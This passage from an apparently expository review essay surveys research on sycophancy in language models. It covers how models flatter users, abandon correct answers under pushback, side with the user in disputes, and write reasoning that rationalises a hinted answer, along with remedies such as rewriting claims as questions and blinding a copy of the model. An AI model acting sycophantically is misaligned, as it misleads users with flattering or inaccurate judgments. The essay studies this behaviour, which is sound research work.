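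Cheng and colleagues also tried plain instructions, which mostly replaced one fault with another. When they told GPT-4o to validate feelings only when appropriate, it validated them in about 93 per cent of its replies to general requests for advice, compared with 22 per cent of human replies. When they told it to challenge the user's premise when appropriate, it accepted the premise only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people. In both cases, GPT-4o seems not to have judged each request individually.

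In this study, the request for two opposite perspectives came closest to considering the opposite. GPT-4o had accepted the user's framing 34 points more often than people did, and with this request it did so 9 points less often. This result is hard to interpret because a reply counted as challenging the user's premise if any part of it did, and a reply with two opposite perspectives will nearly always contain such a part, whichever perspective the model favors.

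### Turning a claim into a question

The man at the dinner could also leave out his opinion and ask whether he was wrong. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change with 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people might answer differently, such as whether pineapple is acceptable on pizza in Italian cuisine. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, with one version of each belief and conviction beginning with "I" and another with "the user". Each of these five claims also had a negative form. Together with the original question, that made eleven versions of each question and 440 prompts in all.

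GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times in 150 to 200 words. Two models then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, saying what the user wants to hear, and seeking the user's approval, for a total score from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored much lower than answers to claims, and among claims, scores rose from statements to beliefs to convictions.

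The researchers then tested three remedies on the claims. In the first, they told the model not to be sycophantic. In the second, they told it to rewrite the claim as a question and answer that question in the same reply. In the third, one model rewrote the claim as a question, and another model, given only the question, answered it.

Dubois and colleagues report estimates from a statistical model instead of average scores. In this kind of model, the chance that an answer scores above some level k follows

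log[P(score > k) / P(score ≤ k)] = η − cₖ,

where cₖ is a fixed threshold for that level. The quantity η adds together the estimates for the remedy, the topic, the answering model and the grader, and also allows for the length of the answer. If only the remedy changes, the odds of scoring above any level change by a factor of e raised to the difference between the two estimates.

For example, the estimate was 1.13 with no remedy and 0.16 when the model rewrote the claim itself. The difference is 0.97, so the odds of a higher score were about 2.6 times lower (e^0.97) with the rewrite. The last column below shows what this means for a score that half of the answers exceed without a remedy.

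| Remedy | Estimate | Odds of a higher score | Answers above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | – | 50% |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 1.9 times lower | 35% |
| Rewrite as a question, then answer | 0.16 | 2.6 times lower | 27% |
| Separate call rewrites the claim | −0.55 | 5.4 times lower | 16% |

The researchers set the estimates to average zero across the conditions they compared, so zero represents average sycophancy, not its absence. An estimate of −0.55 is therefore below average but does not show a bias against the user. The grading scale could not detect such a bias, because an answer that unfairly contradicts the user can still score 0 on every item. Most answers scored low, with a median of 1 out of 15 and none above 11.

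Changing "I" to "the user" had a much smaller effect. This comparison used only claims beginning with "I", which had a separate starting estimate of 1.42. The change of pronoun lowered it to 1.19, while the instruction against sycophancy lowered it to 0.73. If half of the answers exceeded a given level before, about 44 per cent would exceed it after the change of pronoun and 33 per cent after the instruction. The small effect of changing the pronoun agrees with the modest results from *ELEPHANT*, which used different prompts and scoring.

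Some of the advantage of questions may come from how the answers were graded. Someone who asks whether pineapple belongs on pizza has not stated a view, so the answer can hardly agree with it too readily. If the same answer followed "I am convinced that it does", a grader might call it excessive agreement. Unlike Bhalla and Gligorić, Dubois and colleagues did not compare answers to opposite claims, so their scores don't show how often a user's opinion changed the model's verdict. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the scores also don't show whether rewriting made the models more accurate.

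The rewriting did not always produce a neutral question. The claim that shorter hospital stays do not lead to better recovery became a neutral question about whether they do. But a claim that Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", which still hints at an opinion.

The most useful result is that rewriting the claim as a question in a separate call reduced the odds of a higher score about twice as much as rewriting it in the same reply. When the model rewrites the claim in its own reply, the user's original words are still in its context. A separate call is a form of blinding because the answering model receives only the question. It has no information about whether the user was convinced or merely curious, unless the question indicates this.

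### Hiding which side is the user's

Disputes need a different kind of blinding, because the user is a party to the dispute and will usually say so when asking about it. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor tested such a method in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 disputes they wrote about matters such as overhanging trees, inheritance and dirty dishes. Each dispute had two accounts of the same facts, one from each party. The model always read both in full, under the headings "my side" and "their side", and had to say in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them".

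Swapping the headings changes who the user is and nothing else. The researchers also swapped the order of the accounts and averaged over the two orders. For each dispute they calculated

shift = log[P(A) / P(B)] when A is the user − log[P(A) / P(B)] when A is the other party,

where P(A) is the probability that the model sides with party A. The logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. A shift of zero means that the headings made no difference. Unlike in the study of questions, a negative shift really does mean a bias against the user.

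The average shift was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. If a model had no preference between the parties apart from their headings, a shift of 9.34 would mean that it sided with party A 99.1 per cent of the time when A was the user and 0.9 per cent of the time when A was the other party. With a shift of 16.10, these figures would be 99.97 and 0.03 per cent.

A large shift can leave the verdict unchanged. If GPT-4.1 already had an 88 per cent chance of siding with someone described as the other party, a shift of 9.34 would raise this to over 99.99 per cent without changing the most likely answer. The averages therefore don't show how many verdicts depended on the headings. They also don't show how results differed between disputes. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

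Christian and Mazor tried three instructions. The first told the model not to be sycophantic or favour the user for being the one asking. The second told it to ignore the fact that one of the parties was the user, and the third told it to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's average shift stayed above 11 with all three. For GPT-4.1, the second and third instructions reduced the average shift from 9.34 to between 2.5 and 6.6. Even a shift of 2.5 multiplies the odds in the user's favour by about 12.

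Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic clearly made it over-correct, with an average shift of −5.94. If the model had no other preference, it would have a 95 per cent chance of supporting a party described as "them", but only a 5 per cent chance of supporting the same party described as "me".

Imagining not knowing which party was the user was also awkward in this format, because a judge who really didn't know could not answer "You" or "Them". The model had to choose a party on the merits, remember whether that party was the user, and then give the matching word, all without writing anything first.

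The researchers found similar problems in 65 scenarios about loans, promotions and other decisions, in which the model had to ignore a person's race and gender. They compared its answers with those of a copy that had never seen this information. On average, GPT-4.1's preference for "yes" over "no" differed from the copy's by 3.85 logits. When they asked the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, the difference grew to 9.24. For Qwen, it grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

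They also placed a version without race or gender in the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. Bias for or against particular groups was no longer detectable, but the answers still differed from the blinded copy's by 7.25 logits for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen. Some of this difference may come from the longer, more unusual instructions rather than from the information the model was told to ignore.

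People have the same difficulty, as hindsight bias shows. Unlike a person who has already heard the outcome, a model can start over, because it can answer a new prompt with no memory of the conversation.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

In the disputes, the blinded copy saw the same two accounts under headings such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", with randomly chosen letters. The original model then saw the copy's verdict and gave its own. Christian and Mazor combined the two steps as

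P(A) = P(copy picks A) × P(A | copy picks A) + P(copy picks B) × P(A | copy picks B).

If the model always followed its copy, P(A) would be the same whether or not A was the user. Both models usually followed it, and their average shifts became much smaller than with any of the instructions alone. Some bias toward the user remained because the models followed the copy more often when its verdict favoured the user (83 per cent of the time against 76 per cent for GPT-4.1, and 94 against 89 for Qwen). The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85 per cent, but an overall rate has to lie between the other two, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

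Suppose, as a made-up example, that the copy sides with the brother 30 per cent of the time and the original model follows verdicts at GPT-4.1's average rates. If the brother is the user, the model will side with him 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.24, or about 42 per cent of the time. If his sister is the user, it will side with him 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.17, or about 35 per cent of the time. The remaining bias is the difference, seven percentage points. Part of the rise from 30 per cent does not depend on who the user is, because a model that sometimes overrides its copy at random will also move toward an even split.

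Christian and Mazor call the selective overriding "knowing" or "intentional" sycophancy because the model had seen the unbiased verdict. "Intentional" goes further than the evidence, which shows only that supplying the verdict was not enough to remove the bias. Still, the procedure is useful because anyone who reads both verdicts can see when the model has departed from its copy's verdict, without having to trust the model's explanation of its reasoning.

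Getting a model to blind itself was harder. The researchers gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy, and the models sometimes used it well in the decisions involving race and gender. Qwen almost never used it in the disputes. GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20 to 70 per cent of them, depending on the instruction, and most often when it wasn't told to avoid bias. When the models used the tool, they often left out information the copy needed. The successful results come from prompts the researchers had blinded correctly themselves.

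A company could avoid overriding by showing the user the copy's verdict directly. The harder problem is that most people send only one side of the story. If only the man who left the dinner describes it, replacing "I" with "Person D" hides that he is the user, but a copy will still read his claim that his sister ambushed him. It may also guess that Person D wrote the message. Christian and Mazor avoided this problem by supplying an account from each party, but a chatbot would normally have to ask for the other side.

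### Why imagining a reversal did better than imagining ignorance

Bhalla and Gligorić used a five-step prompt that had models imagine that the user held the opposite view, and it brought bias close to zero in four of six models. Christian and Mazor had models imagine ignorance instead, and large biases remained in both of the models they tested. Imagining the opposite view may work better than imagining ignorance, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

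| | Imagined reversal | Imagined ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 |
| Task | Yes-or-no debate questions | Disputes described by both parties |
| Source of the bias | An opinion in the prompt | The user is one of the parties |
| Worked examples | Ten | None |
| Text before the answer | Four steps | None |

The choice of models probably explains part of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B is small and had by far the larger bias, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the other experiment, also kept much of its sycophancy. But it can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1 was much more capable than Qwen and still favoured the user.

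The tasks also differ in how easily a model can ignore the biasing information. In a debate question, the user's opinion is a single sentence, and the rest of the prompt makes sense without it. In the disputes, the headings, the question and both permitted answers all refer to the user.

The most likely reasons for the difference are room to reason and the ten worked examples. A model that must answer with one word cannot write down what it would say in another situation and compare the two answers. Room to reason also mattered in Lee's experiments and in the number puzzle.

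SWAY is also the less strict of the two measures, because it lets changes in opposite directions cancel out and counts a change in probability only if the answer changes too. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the race and gender experiment, removing the information within the conversation reduced the average differences between groups but made individual answers match the blinded copy's less closely. The five-step prompt has passed a test based on averages but not one that compares individual answers.

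Researchers could separate these explanations by testing one set of models on the 60 disputes with four prompts, none containing worked examples. Two prompts would tell the model to imagine that the other party was the user, and two would tell it to imagine not knowing which party was the user. One prompt of each kind would allow written reasoning, and the other would allow only a one-word answer. If reversing the parties worked better in both formats, the content of the instruction would matter. If both instructions worked with reasoning and failed without it, the choice between them would matter much less.

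### When it matters who is asking

In the 60 disputes, who the user is should not affect a model's judgment. Every version includes both accounts, so the headings add no facts about who behaved badly. Outside such experiments, the user's identity can be relevant, and blinding then removes information the model needs.

One claim Dubois and colleagues used is that stopping a prescribed medication is mainly a matter of personal autonomy. Suppose a woman writes that she is convinced of this because she plans to stop taking her medicine tomorrow. If a separate model call turns her message into a general question about autonomy, it removes her plan along with her opinion, and the answer may be balanced but fail to warn her about stopping suddenly.

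Some of this loss is avoidable. A careful redaction can hide which person is the user but keep roles such as "the patient" or "the parent", which matter because a parent, for example, has duties that a neighbour does not. It should also keep track of who said what. A person's admission that they shouted first is better evidence than the other party's claim that they did, and a neutral summary of the dispute could lose that difference. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes depends on knowing a fact. For instance, nobody can decide who is eligible for a women's scholarship without knowing the applicants' gender.

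A model can also have obligations to someone because she is the user. Someone who asks for help preparing for a hearing against her landlord wants an advocate, and a lawyer who argues a client's case is not being sycophantic. A blinded verdict can still help her see how a neutral person might view the dispute, but it shouldn't replace the help she asked for.

For many disputes, it would make sense to separate the verdict from the advice. A copy of the model that isn't told which sibling is the user could judge who behaved worse at the dinner. The copy talking to the brother would still need that information, because if the verdict goes against him, he would have to apologise and arrange to repay the loan.

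## Why the same instruction may work differently in a model

Lord, Lepper and Preston thought that people judge unevenly because contrary possibilities don't occur to them. A language model may side with its user for the same reason, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Its training may have rewarded agreement, it may treat the user's assumptions as settled, or it may lack the information to answer and have little to rely on except the user's opinion. The table applies each explanation to the man who left his mother's birthday dinner.

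| Explanation | Why the model says he was right to leave | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Unused knowledge | It could list reasons for raising a debt at dinner, but nothing in the prompt draws them out | Any prompt that makes it work through the case |
| Rewarded agreement | Raters liked answers that took the user's side | Hiding which side is the user's, or changing the training |
| Accepted assumptions | The word "ambushed" passes into the answer as a fact | Asking whether the sister really ambushed him |
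| Ignorance | It can't tell who was in the wrong, and his is the only opinion it has | More information, such as the sister's account |

Several of these can be true of the same answer, and most experiments fit more than one of them.

### Knowledge that the model does not use

Hills's view that chatbots leave out contrary evidence they have learned resembles the 1984 account of bias in people. If Hills is right, a model should often answer correctly on its own, make mistakes when a user interferes, and correct them when it has to reason.

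There is good evidence that models make this mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots factual questions, then challenged their answers in the same words that Lee later used. The chatbots abandoned some correct answers, even when they had stated high confidence in them.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether written reasoning changes how often models adopt a user's wrong suggestion. They asked six older models about 3,000 factual questions, first neutrally and then with a hint such as "I think the answer might be B". The hint was always wrong and different from the model's neutral answer. The table shows how often each model switched to the hinted answer, with and without written reasoning.

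| Model | Right at first, no reasoning | Right at first, reasoning | Wrong at first, no reasoning | Wrong at first, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 25.2% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 61.4% | 26.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 72.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 53.8% | 20.0% |

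Reasoning made five of the models less likely to follow the hint, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as likely to follow it. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning only lets a model use information it already has.

None of these prompts told the model to consider the opposite. Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the reasoning in cases where three of the models had followed the hint when answering without reasoning but not when answering with it. In the most common pattern, the reasoning never mentioned the hint and examined the suggested answer no more closely than usual. The models seem to have worked the question out again without looking for objections to the user's answer. Koriat's volunteers, by contrast, improved little unless they wrote down a reason against their own choice. The model results therefore support the idea that models have knowledge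 they don't use, but not that considering the opposite has a special role in bringing it out.

### Training that rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues also asked where sycophancy comes from. They took 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. People tended to choose answers that were truthful and answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. Agreement was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

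Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 popular misconceptions on Claude 2's preference model, the network that scored its answers during training. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a bare "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" 95 per cent of the time, but the defence was also far better written. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defence, though for the hardest misconceptions the defence scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access preferred the defence in more than 35 per cent of these hard cases. Few of them were likely to have been flattered by it, since they were rating replies to someone else, so it had probably misled many of them.

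Over the course of its training, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes, but it became no more likely to adopt their wrong answers to factual questions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes things worse. In an idealised version, it turns the original model's probability of writing answer y to prompt x into

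π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the score for the answer, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, to simplify, that every answer agreeing with the user's mistake scores the same and every correction scores one point less. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 20 per cent of the time would then agree about 40 per cent of the time, while one that agreed 1 per cent of the time would still do so less than 3 per cent of the time. A model that was nearly certain to correct the user is therefore well protected, at least against moderate pressure.

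Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They wrote prompts in which a user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of replies to choose from made the selected replies more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

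It is less certain why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt.

Preference training can't be the only reason models agree with a user's wrong opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU along with a wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B"). The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and each did so at least 46.6 per cent of the time. Two of the seven, Pythia and OPT, were trained only to predict text, with no preference training. Models like these do poorly on MMLU and may choose the user's answer just because they repeat a letter they have recently read.

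If a model's bias comes mainly from being rewarded for agreeing with users, a consider-the-opposite instruction only offsets that tendency, and it has nothing to offset on a neutral question. The instruction could also introduce an error, because a model trained to give people what they want may treat "what if the opposite were true?" as a sign that the user wants a different answer, much as volunteers in an experiment may try to please the researcher. No study has tested this.

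### Assumptions that pass without comment

People in conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they assume they share. A presupposition is something a speaker treats as already part of that common ground. For example, "Why does my sister always make a scene?" presupposes that she always does. A listener who answers without objecting has accommodated the presupposition, which then becomes part of the common ground. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, argues that models should not silently accommodate false presuppositions, because misinformation can become established this way.

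In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, chatbots often repeated a user's mistake that they could have corrected. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that each chatbot could match to the right poet. They then wrote 300 messages such as "I love this poem by the poet Sylvia Plath", followed by lines from John Donne and a question about the imagery. The chatbots often discussed the poem as Plath's without mentioning Donne. The user never asked who wrote it, so the chatbots could give an answer that looked helpful without checking the poet's name.

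*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models that reason at length do better. On questions about health, science and general knowledge, these models were 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than models that don't, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false assumptions. Their results also still depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption. Extra reasoning may help so little because the model uses it to answer the question as asked. Unlike in the poem experiment, some of these failures could also be cases where the model didn't know the assumption was false.

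Considering the opposite should work here only if the model reverses the assumption that the message takes for granted. Reversing the brother's suggested verdict leaves the assumption in the word "ambushed" unquestioned. Listing what the message takes for granted and then questioning each item should work better. This may also explain why Bhalla and Gligorić's five-step prompt worked so well on debate questions, where the user's assumption is the disputed claim itself. Nobody appears to have compared reversing a suggested verdict with reversing a message's assumptions.

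### Not knowing the answer

In Feng and colleagues' table, every model switched to the hint more often when its first answer had been wrong. Wrong answers are often guesses, which are easy to give up. The same pattern held in eleven of twelve comparisons when the hint came from "a Stanford professor" instead of the user.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, designed an experiment around this distinction. They gave three models 100 questions from each of two datasets, MMLU and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. After each answer, the user called it incorrect, said that most people disagreed, expressed doubt, or said that a change would mean a lot to them, but never proposed another answer. They then sorted every case by whether the first answer was right and whether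 the model changed it. The percentages below are averages across the two datasets.

| First answer | After pressure | Their name for it | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Robust | 21% | 39% | 61% |
| Right | Changed | True sycophancy | 28% | 26% | 18% |
| Wrong | Kept | Honest uncertainty | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| Wrong | Changed | Uninformed deference | 42% | 25% | 14% |

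These figures imply that Llama changed 82 per cent of its wrong answers and 57 per cent of its right ones. Qwen changed 71 and 40 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini 66 and 22 per cent. Lack of knowledge clearly makes a change more likely, but all three models also changed many right answers. More than half of the answers GPT-5.4 mini changed had been right.

The data don't fully support the names. A model that keeps a wrong answer under pressure may be confidently mistaken, which is not "honest uncertainty". And since the user proposed no alternative, a model that changed a wrong answer had nothing specific to defer to. Between 40 and 45 per cent of those changes were to the right answer. Random switching would do about as well, since it would be right a third of the time on four-option questions and half the time on three-option questions.

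Ignorance doesn't explain the differences between languages well. Qwen answered 70 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in English and 60 per cent in Japanese, yet it abandoned 64 per cent of its right answers in English and only 10 per cent in Japanese. The other models also tended to abandon more answers in languages where they were more accurate, though the pattern was weaker. The comparison covered only six languages, and a follow-up analysis found a clear effect in only one of six cases, so the safest conclusion is that knowing more did not reliably keep the models from abandoning right answers.

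Telling a model to stand firm can help only if ignorance is not the whole problem. Pokharel and Agrawal compared such an instruction with what they call third-person framing and with two prompts that asked for two or three sentences of reasoning, one of them in English whatever the language of the question. The table below shows the share of right answers that the models abandoned under each prompt, because the paper is inconsistent about the sign of the changes. Pokharel and Agrawal write that positive figures mean less sycophancy, but their table subtracts the original rate from the rate with the remedy, so negative figures are the improvements, as a separate list of the rates confirms.

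| Model and questions | No remedy | "Do not change your answer simply because someone disagrees" | Third person | Reason step by step | Reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 48.6% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.7% | 59.7% | 77.2% | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 35.3% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 10.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 42.5% | 16.4% | 31.2% | 9.6% | 8.4% |
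| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 21.4% | 5.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU | 23.4% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 10.2% | 7.0% |

Pokharel and Agrawal conclude that prompts to reason work better than directives. This holds for Llama and Qwen, but for GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest of the three, the plain directive did slightly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and only reasoning in English did better than the directive. The third-person prompt was a poor test of the effect of distance from the user, because it added pressure by telling the model that "others" thought the answer might be wrong, and it asked for the final answer without an explanation.

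The paper also reports that reasoning helped in all four groups. But the figures include drops of 19 and 14 points among answers that the models had already kept under pressure, where there were no changes to prevent. The paper doesn't explain these drops, so it is unclear whether different failures need different remedies.

Without any pressure, reasoning in English raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on MMLU from 79.5 to 87.8 per cent but left it almost unchanged on TruthfulQA (77.0 and 76.2 per cent). The prompt made the model abandon its answers less often on both benchmarks, so on TruthfulQA, at least, added knowledge does not explain the improvement.

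A person who doesn't know the answer should rely more on an expert than on a beginner. Wang and colleagues' models didn't do this, since whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Feng and colleagues, however, found that five of their six models followed the Stanford professor more than they followed the user. Both results may be correct, because a reported expert is a different cue from a user who claims expertise, but they leave it doubtful that models defer more to whoever is more likely to know.

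### Where the user's opinion takes over inside the network

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers passed on by the one below. With a method called the logit lens, researchers can read an intermediate layer as if it were the last and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For each answer option x, they computed

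DS(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min),

where lₓ is the layer's raw score for that option and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest scores among the four. The leading option gets 1 and the weakest gets 0.

Up to about layer 10, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong one stood out, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead when the prompt contained no opinion. When it did contain one, the user's answer pulled ahead, and the right answer never built up a strong lead. The word "overridden" in the paper's title is therefore slightly misleading. In this model, the user's opinion seems to keep the right answer from emerging, so there may be no finished judgment for a prompt to uncover.

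Wang and colleagues then swapped internal activity between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting activity from the neutral run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent on neutral prompts. They describe this as causal proof that late layers produce sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about location than that suggests, because they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer. Replacing that layer's output will tend to replace the answer, whichever layers determined it. They also say they chose layer 32 because the runs differ most there, but elsewhere in the paper they put the peak near layer 23.

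Across the seven models, "I believe" also produced 13.6 per cent more agreement on average than "they believe", and the two wordings led to clearly different activity in the late layers. We would expect this if the models agreed because training rewarded agreeing with users, since only "I believe" presents the opinion as the user's. But if they agreed because they didn't know the answer, the wording shouldn't matter, since a professor's opinion is equally good evidence whoever reports it.

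All of these models answered with a single letter, whereas Feng and colleagues studied three models as they reasoned in writing. They divided each text into ten parts and measured at each point whether the model leaned toward its neutral answer or toward the hint. The model gradually moved away from the hint when reasoning corrected its answer, and moved toward the hint when reasoning misled it. What a model writes, or at least what happens while it writes, can still change an answer that the prompt has already biased.

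### Whether the written counter-case does any work

Suppose a model writes a good paragraph on why the brother may be in the wrong, and then concludes that he is. The paragraph may have caused the verdict, or the model may have reached the verdict for other reasons and written a paragraph to match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes these cases by how the prompt affects the answer. In faithful reasoning it does so through the written text, whereas in rationalisation it does so directly, and the text could look just as convincing. The user's opinion stays in the prompt throughout, so it can always affect the answer directly.

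Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If it then gave a wrong answer, the text had evidently mattered. Gemma-2-9B gave wrong answers in 3.9 per cent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems. The kind of error made little difference. False numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases on difficult arithmetic, while misleading sentences inserted into easy arithmetic led to them in only 6.5 per cent.

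So the written steps seem to matter most where the model can't easily get the answer without them. This suggests that the counter-case in a consider-the-opposite prompt will have little effect on the answer to questions that are easy for the model and a real effect on hard ones, where a bad counter-case could also do the most harm. This is an extrapolation, because Jia and Mu inserted errors into solutions and didn't study opinions or counter-arguments. The pattern was also weaker in a model trained specifically to reason, which followed fewer of the errors.

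Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, point out that editing a model's written reasoning may exaggerate how much that reasoning matters, since the model may react to the visible contradiction. They had small Qwen models follow chains of invented facts ("the r of X is Y"), writing down each link. They left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at one written step with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. Qwen3-4B switched to the answer implied by the replacement in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the replacement was made at a random position. Editing the text changed the answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, and the gap between the two methods was widest on the shortest chains.

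These rates are much higher than Jia and Mu's, probably because the tasks differ. A model that has read thousands of sums can redo one without its written steps, but it has never seen these invented names and needs the intermediate links. Difficulty also had a different effect here, as the smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps when the chains grew longer, with the rate falling from 68 per cent with two links to 30 per cent with six. How much a model relies on its written reasoning therefore varies, and neither study used a question on which a user had taken sides.

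Feng and colleagues studied how models reason when a prompt hints at an answer, and their findings are a reason not to judge a counter-case by how it reads. When models sided with the hint on factual questions, their reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly at the end. On questions of opinion, their reasoning usually listed the advantages of the suggested view and left out its disadvantages. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, gives criteria for spotting both kinds of failure. One is that the model switches from the right answer to the user's answer without new evidence. Another is that the model acknowledges the right answer, then reinterprets the evidence to fit the user's belief. A model could follow every step of a consider-the-opposite prompt and still fail in either of these ways.

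### Reasons in memory and reasons in the text

When people look for reasons against their own view, the search changes what comes to mind, as in the selective accessibility account of anchoring. How hard the search feels also matters, which may be why coming up with ten reasons made hindsight bias worse, while coming up with two did not.

A model's counter-reasons become part of the text from which it computes the next word. The user's opinion stays in that text too, and the model can draw on it as easily as before. The model keeps no record of how hard the reasons were to produce, so if researchers paste a counter-case into its reply and leave the rest of the text the same, it will give the next word the same probabilities as if it had written the counter-case itself. For a person, reading ten reasons differs from producing them, because the reader doesn't experience the struggle to find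 them.

It seems, then, that a long list can't backfire in a model for the reason it does in people, but it might for another reason. A model that has run out of good reasons will often write poor ones, and a repetitive list resembles the writing of someone with a weak case. Because the model learned from human writing, it may then treat the case as weak. A long list could also have more influence than a short one, since ten reasons against the user's view take up more of the text than two. These are inferences from how models work. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of reasons in a consider-the-opposite prompt for a model.

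When people struggle to find reasons for an alternative, they can take that difficulty as a sign that the alternative is weak. A model, however, will usually produce a fluent case against almost any answer, and it is an open question whether the model then gives a weak case less weight than a strong one. If it doesn't, the instruction will change correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

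The most informative experiment would control the counter-case and leave nothing to the model's own invention. Researchers would take questions with known answers, add a user who favours one side, and paste one of several paragraphs into the model's reply before it gives its verdict. The paragraph could be a strong argument against the user, a weak one, or a passage of the same length about something else. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between models, offers a useful template. It contrasts plausible but wrong arguments about a specific question with empty text that says only that an answer "fits the overall context". The effect of a paragraph c on a model that has read message m would be

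E(c) = log[P(A | m, c) / P(B | m, c)] − log[P(A | m) / P(B | m)],

where A is the user's answer and B the other one. Suppose the model starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the user's answer and a strong argument brings it to even odds, so that E is −1.39. If the empty paragraph does the same, the argument's content had nothing to do with it. If the unused-knowledge explanation is right, only the strong argument should have much effect, and it should improve answers even when the user has expressed no opinion.

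A second experiment would ask the model for one, two, five or ten reasons and compare the results with those from pasted lists of good reasons of the same length. If the strategy worked less well with ten of the model's own reasons but not with ten good ones, that would suggest the quality of the reasons was responsible. Researchers could also add remarks such as "it is hard to think of another" to an otherwise identical list. If these remarks made the model return to the user's view, it would be reproducing the human effect from signs of difficulty in the text, without any feeling of effort.

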